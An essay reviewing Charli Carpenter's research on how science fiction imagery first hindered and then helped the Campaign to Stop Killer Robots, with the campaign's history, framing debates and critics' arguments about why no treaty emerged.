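# Charli Carpenter on science fiction and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

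## The campaign, the article's question and its method

Charli Carpenter is a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst who studies why advocacy groups take up some causes and pass over others. In *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, Carpenter asked what part science fiction had played in the effort to ban autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", and the coalition of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) that has pressed for a ban since April 2013 is named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The name readily calls to mind the Terminator films, and Carpenter wanted to know whether such associations affected the politics.

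It is puzzling that no major disarmament organisation took up the cause of a ban until 2012. Films about murderous machines had been popular for decades; the first Terminator came out in 1984. In August 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wrote in the Guardian about the first armed battlefield robots in Iraq and predicted a robot arms race. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), which extracts the article, includes his demand for international legislation. On the international politics blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter traced scholars' calls for a ban back to at least 2004.

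If popular films were enough to start a movement against killer robots, the movement should have started much earlier. Fiction could still have helped a campaign once one existed, or contributed to the delay. Carpenter ultimately argued that it did both.

Carpenter had already explained the delay without reference to films. In *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (2011), Carpenter noted that campaigners had won bans on several weapons since the early 1990s, while at least as many comparable weapons drew no campaign at all. Carpenter argued that much of the difference results from decisions inside a few highly connected organisations, and that governments and the people who first raise an issue matter less than one might expect. Carpenter used autonomous weapons in that article as a case in which no campaign existed. In the blog post, Carpenter wrote that the presence or absence of two organisations,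 Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, did most to decide which weapons campaigns became prominent.

In *Explaining the Advocacy Agenda*, Carpenter, Duygulu and colleagues (2014) asked focus groups of people who worked on human security what makes such an organisation hesitate over a particular issue. Participants named five kinds of factor: the person promoting the issue, the organisation that might adopt it, the wider political context, the attributes of the issue itself, and relations within the network of advocates. When they judged specific candidate issues, they cited the issue's attributes and relations within the network far more consistently than the other factors. A strong association with Hollywood is an attribute of an issue, and the 2016 article can reasonably be read as a close look at that one attribute.

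### How the campaign began

The first organised group was the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). Four academics who had read each other's papers founded it in September 2009 at a meeting in Sheffield, which one of them joined online. They were Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. According to *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), autonomous weapons had appeared in all the American forces' planning documents since the early 2000s, but states had not discussed the ethical or humanitarian side among themselves at all. In its mission statement, ICRAC asked them to start. At a workshop in Berlin in September 2010, 21 participants signed a longer statement.

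ICRAC had no link to the people who had won weapons treaties until Richard Moyes, a veteran of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, approached the group and then took its concerns to other NGOs. In March 2012 Moyes's organisation, Article 36, called for a ban, and its *Killer robots debate gets serious* describes it as the first NGO to do so. In *Ban autonomous armed robots*, Bolton, Nash and Moyes wrote that a landmine and an autonomous robot work on the same principle. Each uses force in response to a signal, whether the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. This comparison linked an unfamiliar weapon to one that most governments had already agreed to give up. The three writers also expected some readers to dismiss the whole subject as "science fiction".

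Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012. On 19 October representatives of seven NGOs met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. On 19 November Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, and called for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Its case rested mainly on the protection of civilians. It argued that such weapons could not reliably tell a civilian from a soldier or weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that nobody could clearly be held to account for what they did. Human Rights Watch conceded that the weapons did not exist yet, and reported that many experts expected them in 20 to 30 years. Unlike landmine campaigners, who could show governments people who had lost their legs, the coalition had no victims to show.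 For most audiences the only pictures available came from films, which is one reason the case suits a study of fiction so well.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. The day before, the organisers held a conference for 60 people from 33 NGOs, and Wareham (2013) compiled the proceedings in *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*. According to the campaign's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), nine organisations sat on the steering committee, and several members had worked on the bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers. People in this field use the term "humanitarian disarmament" for efforts to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. In the launch statement, Sharkey assured readers that killer robots were not self-willed "Terminator"-style machines.

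Carpenter's article misdates the campaign's launch to April 2003, plainly a misprint, and *Losing Humanity* to October 2012. The second error matters a little more because it hides the order of events. The NGOs agreed to form a coalition a month before the report came out and made the issue famous.

Diplomats then moved quickly by their own standards. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked the Human Rights Council for national moratoria, and 20 states spoke on the subject for the first time. Only the United Kingdom openly opposed a ban. The issue then passed to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a forum in Geneva that decides by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. None did, and on 15 November 2013 the member states agreed to hold a four-day meeting of experts (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Our first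 year of campaigning*). It took place in May 2014. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, counted 87 participating countries, five of which called for a ban.

That meeting came 27 months after Human Rights Watch's first contact with ICRAC. ICRAC's founders had spent longer than that making almost no progress with governments. The sequence fits Carpenter's earlier theory about well-connected organisations, but it is only one case, and drones were also drawing attention to remote killing in the same years.

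### What scholars mean when they say fiction matters

Researchers in international relations, the study of politics between states, have written a lot about popular fiction. Carpenter divides their work into three approaches.

Some scholarship on fiction and politics is pedagogical, using fiction to teach. Daniel Drezner's *Theory of International Politics and Zombies* works out what each of the main theories of international relations would predict if the dead rose and governments had to respond. Other work is interpretive and examines the political ideas in stories. Wang (2013), in *The Currency of Fantasy*, points to Jutta Weldes, who connected Star Trek with American foreign policy. Explanatory work examines whether a story affected real events. Maia Gemmill and Daniel Nexon studied how the Christian right in the United States reacted to Harry Potter and tried to get the books removed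 from schools and libraries.

A scholar can do excellent pedagogical or interpretive work without showing that fiction affects politics. Zombies may help a student understand realism, the theory that states mostly pursue power and security, without changing any government's foreign policy. Interpretive work comes closer to showing an effect, but the direction of influence is hard to establish. If a television series and a government's foreign policy share the same assumptions, the series may have influenced the policy, the policy may have influenced the series, or the writers and officials may have picked up those assumptions growing up in the same country.

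A study from the robot debate shows how hard this is to untangle. Nicholas Maradin's study, introduced by Altmann and his co-editors, examined US Air Force advertisements that used science-fiction imagery. Maradin concluded that influence runs both ways. Existing weapons shape the futures that film-makers imagine, and the films then make the weapons look exciting and even guide what engineers try to build. His conclusion is plausible, but a close reading of advertisements cannot reveal what viewers went on to think or do.

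Scholars in this field often distinguish first-order representations, which are offered as fact (news reports, speeches), from second-order representations, which are offered as fiction (films, novels). Carpenter asks whether second-order representations of killer robots changed what NGOs and diplomats did.

A causal effect is one thing bringing about another, as when someone watches The Terminator, becomes alarmed as a result and joins a campaign. To support a claim like that, a researcher would need to show that the film came before the alarm and have some reason to think the alarm would not have come without it.

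Something has a constitutive effect when it shapes the shared meanings within which people act. If the word "robot" calls to mind a metal skeleton with red eyes, a diplomat who hears "killer robot" begins with different assumptions than one who hears "autonomous weapon". This can be true even if neither ever changes their mind about a treaty. Evidence for such an effect comes from how people talk, what they take for granted and what they feel they have to explain.

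For the constitutive side Carpenter draws on Iver Neumann and Daniel Nexon, the editors of *Harry Potter and International Relations* (2006), who distinguish four effects:

- An informing effect occurs when fiction supplies the diffuse background knowledge that people bring to a political issue. Someone who has never read a page of military doctrine may still have a firm picture of what an armed robot does.
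- An enabling effect occurs when fiction makes a political action easier, for example by lending it a familiar story.
- A determining effect is the strongest of the four, with fiction settling what people believe or do.
- A naturalizing effect occurs when fiction makes one view of the world look like the way things simply are.

According to Sara Davies's account of the book in Duck of Minerva's *Review of Harry Potter and International Relations* (2007), the editors thought it was too soon to say that Harry Potter had informed or determined anything in politics. Western officials had borrowed from Star Wars and Joseph Conrad's *Heart of Darkness* in speeches, but were not yet borrowing from Harry Potter. The editors saw a naturalizing effect as a real possibility for the future, because the novels present politics as a contest between good and evil and readers may come to find that natural.

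Carpenter works mainly with the informing and enabling effects, which seems the right choice given the available evidence. Campaigners can describe the images that journalists bring to an interview, and an observer can hear a diplomat mention a film. Naturalizing is much harder to study by asking people, since it works best on those who do not notice it. Claiming a determining effect is close to claiming causation, and would need a kind of comparison that a handful of interviews cannot provide. Carpenter also adds two effects to the list: a disabling effect, when fiction makes a political action harder, and a lubricating effect, when talk about fiction eases relations between people.

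Causal and constitutive effects are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. Saying that a familiar story made the campaigners' work easier implies that the work would have been harder without it. Claims about disabling effects also depend on what would have happened otherwise. So a researcher who calls an effect constitutive still has to answer the usual questions about evidence, at least when claiming that it made something easier or harder.

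### The evidence and its limits

Carpenter complained that earlier scholarship asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely investigated it. The article combines three kinds of evidence. Carpenter held unstructured interviews, which have no fixed list of questions, with supporters and opponents of a ban. Carpenter also did a content analysis of the campaign's materials, reading them systematically to see how often and in what way they used fictional images. The third source was Carpenter's attendance at four events where campaigners and officials gathered, in Oslo (2012), London and New York (2013), and Geneva (2014).

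Each of these sources fills some of the gaps left by the others. In an interview, people give the account of themselves that they want on record. Campaign materials show what an organisation chose to make public, whatever its staff say about it. An observer at a meeting hears the jokes and asides that nobody would think to mention in an interview, and it is hard to see how Carpenter could have found a lubricating effect without being in the room.

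Carpenter had studied autonomous weapons as one of several research cases since 2007, and on the day *Losing Humanity* appeared was already discussing in public why its focus on civilians was good politics. Such long familiarity gives a researcher access and makes it easier to notice what is unusual. It also means that some interviewees probably knew Carpenter's views on how to frame the issue.

Carpenter calls the article a "plausibility probe", which in political science means a preliminary study to find out whether an idea deserves a larger and more expensive test. It covers a single campaign. Carpenter does not say how many interviews there were and could not share the transcripts, so readers cannot work out what share of the interviewees held a given view or check her interpretation of what they said.

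A design like this can show, without statistics, that something happens. If several campaigners independently describe reporters who open with a question about the Terminator, then fiction is present in the campaign's work. The design can also cast doubt on simple explanations. If films created the movement, at least some of its founders should mention them when asked how they became concerned.

Campaigners' accounts of what influenced them may be unreliable. People are often poor judges of where their worries came from, and a disarmament professional who wants governments to listen has a motive for not crediting a film. Interviews with campaigners also miss people who found the subject too silly to work on. Interviewing opponents helps only a little, since they too cared enough about the issue to take a side.

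Studying one campaign also cannot show how large any of these effects were. That would require a comparison, ideally with a weapon that raised similar legal worries but had no such presence in popular culture. Blinding lasers would make an interesting second case. Ray guns are about as old a cliché as killer robots, yet states banned blinding lasers in advance in 1995, so either the cliché did that campaign no serious harm or its organisers found a way around it.

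## How science fiction kept the issue off the agenda, and how campaigners responded

In 2009 Carpenter asked staff at the leading disarmament organisations about autonomous weapons, and the question puzzled many of them. They pointed out that people in war zones faced far more serious threats, and that nobody had yet developed or deployed these weapons. Carpenter recalled on Duck of Minerva that one of them said, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both declined to take up the issue. As late as the spring of 2011, no NGO had formally put it on its agenda.

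Carpenter's explanation of science fiction's disabling effect, in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, starts from the earlier finding that a few well-connected organisations largely decide which weapons attract a campaign. Their staff look for issues that are "ripe", meaning that political interest is already growing and officials are likely to listen. A weapon that everyone knows from films seems to belong to the distant future, so it looks unripe. It is also embarrassing to raise, because disarmament advocates need diplomats and military lawyers to take them seriously, and an advocate who brings up killer robots may find them less receptive on cluster bombs. So the large organisations decline the issue and smaller groups follow their lead, leaving it without a sponsor.

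Carpenter borrows the term "science-fictionalization" from the political scientists Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall, who asked in 2008 why governments make no serious effort to find out what UFOs are. They claimed only that science had not ruled out alien craft. In their view, the media helped keep the subject off limits by treating it as science fiction. Everyday mockery also kept people quiet, without anyone having to organise it, because those who might have asked questions saw how others were dismissed for asking. Wendt and Duvall tied the idea to a much grander theory, in which the authority of modern states depends on the assumption that humans are in charge of the world. Carpenter doesn't need that theory, only the mechanism by which people lose standing for raising a subject, whatever its merits.

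The 2009 interviews are good evidence for this because Carpenter collected them before any campaign existed, while the people interviewed were still refusing to take up the issue. But the remark about norms is ambiguous. "Science fiction" may have been a rude way of saying that the weapons did not exist, in which case the films had nothing to do with it. Carpenter's argument requires the films to have had an influence, and Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) defends that reading. In it, Carpenter writes that NGOs turned down ICRAC's requests for help precisely because of the hype around such weapons, and that they feared critics would accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. That second worry makes sense only if the films mattered. But the same people also gave the ordinary reasons, and the published material does not show which weighed more.

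The history of blinding lasers suggests that the ordinary reasons can by themselves do much to keep a weapon off the agenda. In the 1970s, governments discussed these lasers under the heading of future weapons, in a committee of a Red Cross diplomatic conference. Napalm had already done terrible damage, and lasers seemed less urgent by comparison. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986. By then the technology had advanced, soldiers had used some laser systems in the field, and supporters of a ban could discuss lasers separately from other weapons. The Red Cross adopted the issue in 1989 and held four expert meetings over the next two years. States agreed on the ban in October 1995.

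Blinding lasers were new, but everybody could imagine going blind. With autonomous weapons, people have a vivid picture of the weapon but no particular picture of the harm, since a bullet fired by a robot leaves the same wound as any other bullet. This is awkward for campaigners, who would rather people forgot that image of the weapon, even though it is the most memorable thing about their issue. But the laser case also shows that action on a weapon can be delayed for years simply because officials consider it a future problem, and some of the delay over robots would probably have happened even if nobody had ever made a film about them.

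Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, show that Carpenter's own figures from 2009 raise a further problem. Autonomous weapons were absent from the disarmament groups' agenda that year, but so were depleted uranium munitions and the use of explosive weapons in towns and cities, which had killed many civilians in Iraq. Hollywood had not made either of those subjects seem silly. Disarmament groups neglect most weapons most of the time, so the disabling effect can explain only whatever extra reluctance they had about autonomous weapons.

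### Why the refusals ended

According to Carpenter, the subject looked much less fantastic by 2012. Drone strikes had killed civilians and made remote warfare publicly controversial, and armed forces were openly funding research that pointed towards greater autonomy. Carpenter also credits a September 2011 speech by Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, with establishing the issue as a valid concern for the disarmament community. Human Rights Watch published its report a year later.

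Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that ripeness explains much of this. They compared six weapons campaigns, using interviews, links between the organisations' websites and the career histories of staff, and found the same few people near the centre of one campaign after another. When a campaign winds down, these people have skills and contacts that suit another like it. Organisations also compete to get involved early, because the founders of a coalition decide how to present the issue and who may join.

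Richard Moyes fits this description well. In March 2008, four years before his organisation Article 36 called for a ban, he was director of policy at Landmine Action, a London charity. Oneindia's *Anti-landmine campaigners to protest against "war robots"* (2008), which relays a New Scientist story, reports that Landmine Action already wanted a treaty against autonomous armed robots like the one against landmines. Moyes compared the robots to a recent type of cluster bomb, whose bomblets come down by parachute, scan the ground for heat and detonate only if they find some. He objected to sensors making a decision that he thought belonged to people.

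So at least one experienced campaigner took the issue seriously very early, despite the films, but he found little support inside his own organisation and no campaign followed. In 2011 he left and founded Article 36 with Thomas Nash, who had coordinated the coalition against cluster munitions. Nash told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that he and his co-founder could not find an existing organisation where they would be free to work on any weapon that needed attention.

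This account convincingly explains who started the campaign and why it looked so much like the landmine campaign, but the timing is harder to explain. Work on cluster munitions had declined after the treaty came into force in August 2010, which freed up people, but two other global campaigns were already competing for the same staff and money. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who became the coalition's coordinator, recalled that autonomous weapons first appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011 and that colleagues passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency". Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think Article 36's public call in March 2012 pushed Human Rights Watch to act before it lost control of the issue. But Human Rights Watch had already contacted ICRAC in February. It may have known about Article 36's plans, since the people involved knew one another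 well, but that is a guess.

Their point about Kellenberger's speech is stronger. He said that everything would depend on the quality of the sensors and programming, and he asked his audience to consider that such systems might cause fewer civilian casualties than conventional weapons. That is an odd speech to prompt a campaign for a ban. But if ridicule was the obstacle, his conclusions may have mattered less than the fact that a president of the Red Cross had discussed the subject seriously in public. The Human Rights Watch memo appeared the following month.

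Fear of ridicule plausibly explains at least part of the reluctance in 2009. The movement of staff between organisations better explains the launch itself. Drones and military research had been in the news for years, which may have made people more willing to listen but does not explain why the campaign began in 2012 rather than 2010.

### The name, the mascot and the logo

After taking up the issue, campaigners still had to deal with its association with science fiction films. They acknowledged the association and then moved the discussion on to real weapons and law, a response Carpenter calls "de-science-fictionalization."

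Article 36 tried to do this mostly through vocabulary. It used its comparison with landmines to make the legal point that anyone using a weapon set off by its victim can rarely be sure of sparing civilians. A military lawyer could have read most of that without thinking of science fiction. Human Rights Watch instead put "killer robots" in the subtitle of *Losing Humanity*. Wareham credited the phrase to Jody Williams, who had led the landmine campaign. Williams may well have proposed it for this campaign, but the press had been using it for years. The Register's *Landmine charity* (2008) had reported the Landmine Action proposal under the headline "Ban the killer robots before it's too late!"

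One argument for adopting the phrase "killer robots" was that journalists would use it anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, explained this to Carpenter with a line from the fantasy series *Game of Thrones*, in which Tyrion Lannister advises wearing an insult as armour. Garlasco thought that campaigners who never mentioned science fiction would be avoiding an obvious subject, and that it was better to bring it up briefly and then move on to the real world.

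The campaign used two vocabularies. Its press releases put "killer robots" in the title because ordinary readers would understand it, then moved quickly to the technical and legal points. With governments and military lawyers, campaigners talked about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". According to Good Authority, Wareham told Carpenter that campaigners kept repeating their early assurance that they did not mean the Terminator.

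Campaigners also used humour. At the London launch, a friendly, human-shaped robot called David Wreckham crossed Parliament Square handing out stickers. Wareham said that campaigners loved robots and objected only to arming them, and a cheerful robot conveyed this faster than a leaflet could. After some argument over the logo, the campaign chose gears and a crosshair, and avoided anything resembling a metal skeleton with glowing eyes.

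Peter Asaro, one of ICRAC's founders, told Carpenter that the campaigners decided to leave out the "Skynet" fear, named after the military computer network in the Terminator films that turns against humanity. This was a more substantial choice than the mascot or logo, which affected only how the campaign looked, because it removed an argument. Some supporters presumably worried about losing control of military machines, and the worry is not foolish just because it appeared in a film first. But the campaign's case rested on civilian protection and accountability, which did not depend on machines revolting, and any mention of a revolt would have given opponents an easy reply.

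The campaign's name attracted press coverage. Mines Action Canada, a member of the coalition, listed headlines from the spring of 2013, including a BBC report on the call to ban "killer robots" and a Metro story about the campaign's "we're serious" message. A campaign against landmines would probably not have needed to tell reporters it was serious. Another headline, from the technology site TGDaily, referred to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov.

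The coverage also used the science fiction images that campaigners had tried to avoid. When governments met in Geneva in May 2014, the Wall Street Journal ran a headline about "Judgment Day" for killer robots with a still from RoboCop. Reuters used a similar headline and an image from The Terminator. Later that year Angela Kane, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament, said that states should outlaw autonomous weapons, and her remarks appeared alongside a stock photo of Terminators.

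It is unclear how much the campaign's name contributed to this. Carpenter points out that journalists were illustrating stories about military robots with Terminators as early as 2007, and that op-ed authors were often dismayed by what editors did to their articles. In the blog post *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter attributes most of the science-fiction framing to the media and independent bloggers, and rather little to the campaign's NGOs. In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) hold the campaign more responsible, arguing that it used science-fiction imagery to get around the complexity of the issue. Probably the pictures would have appeared under any name, and this name gave editors no reason to look for different ones.

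Pictures of humanoid robots from the future also draw attention away from weapons that have no face and already find targets with sensors. In 2008 The Register mocked the proposed ban, arguing that killer robots in this sense were already widespread. So campaigners had to answer people who thought the weapons were nothing new as well as people who thought they were a fantasy.

Human Rights Watch has since used plainer language, at least in places. The subtitle of its 2025 report, *A Hazard to Human Rights*, uses "Autonomous Weapons Systems", where the 2012 report used "Killer Robots". The 2025 cover still shows a person shielding their face from approaching weapons. One title isn't enough to establish a trend, but campaigners have less need of a nickname once their audience accepts that the weapons are real.

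### The charge of scaremongering

Critics accused the campaign of using films to frighten people. Gregory McNeal did so in Forbes in February 2013, before its public launch. At the Geneva meeting, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who thinks autonomous weapons might behave better than soldiers, said the coalition's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy opened his slides with a picture from Terminator 2 and promised an "objective" view that would not demonise the weapons.

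Carpenter replied that critics had the facts backwards. No campaigner at Geneva invoked RoboCop or the Terminator in arguments on the floor. Speakers defending the weapons brought up science fiction to make the other side look hysterical. This closely fits the idea of science-fictionalization, in which a proposal can be easily discredited by associating it with a film.

McNeal's complaint has some basis, though. Carpenter's reference list for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* includes two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on Human Rights Watch's. The second came out days before the Geneva meeting. Newspaper editors did not write these headlines. Campaigners were careful about such references in front of diplomats and less so elsewhere, which is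 normal for advocacy. Researchers have used surveys to test whether these references actually frighten the public.

The writer Joshua Foust suggested that people worried about autonomous weapons partly because American science fiction had taught them that independent machines would destroy humanity. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter answered that the same culture is full of likeable armed robots, such as Data in Star Trek, R2-D2 in Star Wars and the reprogrammed Terminator who protects people in the second film. Some readers objected that these characters mostly want to be human, or win our sympathy by fighting worse machines. Carpenter's examples show that fiction has no single message about robots, but they don't establish which robots people remember when they think about war.

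In Carpenter's interviews, only one early supporter of a ban said The Terminator had frightened them. The others traced their concern to military research, ethics and the laws of war. Critics were already using films against the campaign by the time of the interviews, so the near-unanimity of these answers should not be given too much weight.

Statements from before the campaign are better evidence. In 2008, before anyone accused Moyes or Noel Sharkey of leading a panic inspired by Hollywood, both were already making the arguments they made later. Moyes talked about bomblets and heat sensors, and Sharkey said that robots would never be able to tell combatants from non-combatants. A film could still have interested them in robots before they found the legal arguments, but these early statements make it hard to believe that the campaign invented those arguments to cover up a fear of the Terminator.

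More interviews are unlikely to add much, but private documents from before 2012 could. The memo that circulated at Human Rights Watch would be a good place to start, because its author was writing for colleagues and did not have to answer critics.

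## How science fiction helped campaigners, and whether it hurt the treaty effort

The films that had made officials wary of the issue became useful once a campaign existed, because almost everyone already had some idea of what a killer robot was. Carpenter's 2016 article describes three ways science fiction helped campaigners.

Science fiction helped campaigners start conversations. A "killer robots" sticker on a laptop invites questions that a sticker about the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would not. Fiction also gave people on opposite sides something to talk about. In one of Carpenter's examples, The Matrix, a film in which machines have enslaved humanity, served as common ground with an opponent of a ban. Liking the same film may make people more willing to talk again, even though it won't change their minds about weapons law.

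Fiction also helped with marketing. A remake of RoboCop reached cinemas in February 2014, three months before governments first met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Its subject was unusually close to the campaign's, since in the film American robots patrol Tehran while the law keeps them off the streets at home. Mary Wareham reviewed it on the campaign's website, aiming to catch the attention of its director and star. This was sensible because famous supporters had helped the landmine campaign a great deal.

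Third, science fiction gave campaigners leverage. They could tell governments that the campaign had not yet used the Terminator language, a polite threat that it could do so to frighten the public if talks went nowhere. The threat depended on the restraint campaigners had shown in front of diplomats.

The evidence is better for some of these effects than for others. It is plausible that a sticker starts conversations, and it matters little whether it does. The claim that campaigners gained leverage over governments is harder to support, because a threat gives leverage only if the other side minds it. Newspapers were already printing pictures of Terminators next to stories about the talks, so a diplomat might reasonably have thought that the campaigners had little left to threaten. Campaigners' own accounts can establish that they used the argument, but only the officials who heard it could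 say whether it worked.

### Jokes among activists and diplomats

Carpenter's "lubricating effect" is the way science fiction eases relations between people. Activists who spend long days in conference rooms joke about robots with each other, and then with the diplomats they are trying to persuade. Richard Moyes of Article 36 had a leaflet about "robot diplomats", a joke that imagined robots doing the diplomats' job instead of the soldier's. Tom Malinowski, then at Human Rights Watch, used a Terminator 2 video in the same period that his organisation was assuring the press it did not mean the Terminator. Using the video was compatible with that message, because this kind of joke works between people who all know that the real subject is something else.

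Carpenter attended the meetings, so the claim that people made these jokes is about as well supported as any in the article. Carpenter also infers that the jokes made policymaking more effective, which is much harder to show. People who already get on well tend to joke more, so the good relations may have produced the humour. Campaigners and diplomats also had coffee breaks, receptions and years of shared meetings to bring them together. The landmine campaigners built close relations with friendly governments without help from science fiction.

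Carpenter returned to the idea in *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, a World Politics Review column written shortly after the CCW's December 2021 review conference. The column describes personal connections between campaigners and delegates as a "social lubricant" for building new norms, and cites the loss of informal contact during the pandemic as one reason for slow progress, but it doesn't mention films as a source of those connections. The more defensible claim is probably that informal contact matters to treaty-making and that science fiction supplied some of the small talk in this campaign.

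### The argument that the imagery backfired

Attention can also hurt a campaign. Solovyeva and Hynek asked why ten years of campaigning had produced no treaty. They blame much of the failure on reducing an unusually complicated class of weapon to a frightening picture, though they don't object to the campaign's ethical goals.

The Terminator doesn't help readers understand the distinctions that Solovyeva and Hynek draw between weapons. They sort weapons along two scales: how much of an attack (finding, tracking and striking a target) the weapon carries out by itself, and whether it follows a fixed script or can adapt to what it senses. A landmine attacks with no human involvement, but its script is very simple. Israel's Harpy drone can loiter for hours and then destroy a radar it has found, though people choose the area and the target is a machine. The SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border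 between the two Koreas, can target people, but it stands in a zone that nobody may enter. Solovyeva and Hynek reserve the term "autonomous weapon" for systems that can select and attack a human target without a person stepping in, which is narrower than the usual definition.

Their theory builds on securitization, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival that calls for emergency measures. They speak of "over-securitization" when advocates make a problem look more urgent than it would in a debate among experts. This can win supporters and raise public fear while making a treaty less likely, because opponents can easily dismiss an exaggerated claim. They describe two mechanisms.

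"Hybridization" is the blurring of the line between the people who raise an alarm and the people who hear it. Scientists, companies, UN officials, governments and journalists all took up the campaign's message, and the campaign lost control of it. By the time of the study, 4,502 researchers had signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban, and 247 organisations had pledged not to be involved with such weapons. These supporters disagreed about what killer robots were and whether they already existed. Human Rights Watch's definition covered weapons that attack any target, while Amnesty International's required human targets. Only some definitions required artificial intelligence. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, said that killer robots did not yet exist, while another group said they already did.

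"Grafting" means attaching a new cause to something people already accept or fear. The political scientist Richard Price used the word for the way campaigners tied landmines to the long-standing taboo on chemical weapons. Solovyeva and Hynek extend the term to science fiction and call this "diagonal" grafting, because it connects weapons law with popular culture instead of with other law. They also count appeals to the fear that AI will turn against people as diagonal grafting.

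The evidence for hybridization is better. China told the Geneva talks in 2018 that the weapons still lacked a clear and agreed definition, and Russia had complained in 2017 that no working samples existed. Both objections match confusions that the study documents. But governments that want to delay can always ask for a better definition. In 2018 Russia proposed one that covered only weapons operating without any participation by an operator, which would exclude nearly everything an army is likely to buy. The landmine campaign also had many voices, including more than a thousand NGOs, several UN agencies and Princess Diana, and it won its treaty. Solovyeva and Hynek would answer that everyone knows what a landmine is. In that case, their explanation depends mostly on the complexity of the weapons and much less on the number of supporters.

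Carpenter's evidence that the media supplied most of the science-fiction imagery counts against the grafting argument. Solovyeva and Hynek largely concede the point, saying that the mass media attached the Terminator to the issue and that campaigners repeatedly tried to dispel the image. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has advised campaigners, said he had asked journalists to stop using it and had "failed miserably". The study treats the media's use of the image as an unintended result of hybridization, with journalists as part of the enlarged movement. That explanation gets the order of events wrong, since journalists were putting Terminators next to stories about military robots in 2007, years before the campaign began.

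Their best example of harm comes from Christopher Ford, a senior arms control official in the first Trump administration. In 2020 Ford said that activists had built their public message around "Skynet" imagery to provoke an emotional reaction, and that the world was hardly on a slippery slope to Skynet. Campaigners had decided to leave the argument about a rogue computer network out of their case, but the association still gave an opponent an easy reply, as the theory predicts. It is unclear whether the reply changed anything, because the United States also had substantial military reasons to resist a ban and argued in Geneva that autonomy could make strikes more accurate and save civilian lives.

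The study relies on a selection of public statements. These show that the message was inconsistent and that some officials mocked it, but not that any government would have supported a treaty if the message had been more sober.

### Slaughterbots

Campaigners, as well as newspapers, used science fiction. In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, made with Russell's advice. It opens with a businessman on stage demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of the drones then kill politicians and students, and nobody can find out who sent them. Russell appears at the end and tells viewers that the technology is within reach. The campaign showed the film at an event during that month's talks in Geneva.

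The institute was not formally a member of the campaign, but it shared the campaign's goal, and the film's screening in Geneva is hard to reconcile with the idea that campaigners kept fiction away from diplomats. Solovyeva and Hynek also cite frightening videos that the campaign itself and PAX released in later years. Carpenter's finding about restraint describes the campaign's first years fairly well but should not be applied much beyond them.

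Still, *Slaughterbots* avoids the parts of the Terminator story that campaigners found embarrassing. Its drones have no faces or wishes of their own, do what their owners want, and look like something a hobbyist might buy. The film's warning is about cheap weapons in the hands of murderers. That is a real argument about real technology, but it differs from the campaign's original case about soldiers, civilians and the laws of war. The film is an odd kind of de-science-fictionalization, since it replaces the Terminator story with a better story.

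The film's title has since become a name for actual weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), its chair, Max Tegmark, says that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". A word from a second-order representation, the film, now appears in a statement offered as fact. This is the kind of constitutive effect Carpenter was looking for, but so far it is mostly an organisation reusing its own successful title. It would be stronger evidence if diplomats with no connection to the film began to use the word.

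### Other explanations for the missing treaty

Besides science fiction, there are several more ordinary possible explanations for the treaty effort's difficulties. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two political scientists in Germany, compared the campaign with the earlier ones against blinding lasers and landmines. They agree that the phrase "killer robots" makes the issue seem futuristic and therefore less urgent. But they treat this as one of several weaknesses, and they mainly criticize the campaign for copying its predecessors too closely.

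Rosert and Sauer start with the legal argument. Landmine campaigners said that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child, which was true and would stay true. The same objection to autonomous weapons may one day stop being true if sensors improve. Rosert and Sauer would rather argue that letting a machine decide to kill someone violates human dignity, however accurate the machine is.

They also think a ban is poorly suited to autonomous weapons. A treaty can ban landmines because a landmine is a recognisable object, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and a drone with the function switched on may look identical to one under remote control. So they propose a rule requiring human control over the use of force, rather than a ban on a category of weapons. The campaign had begun moving in this direction by 2019.

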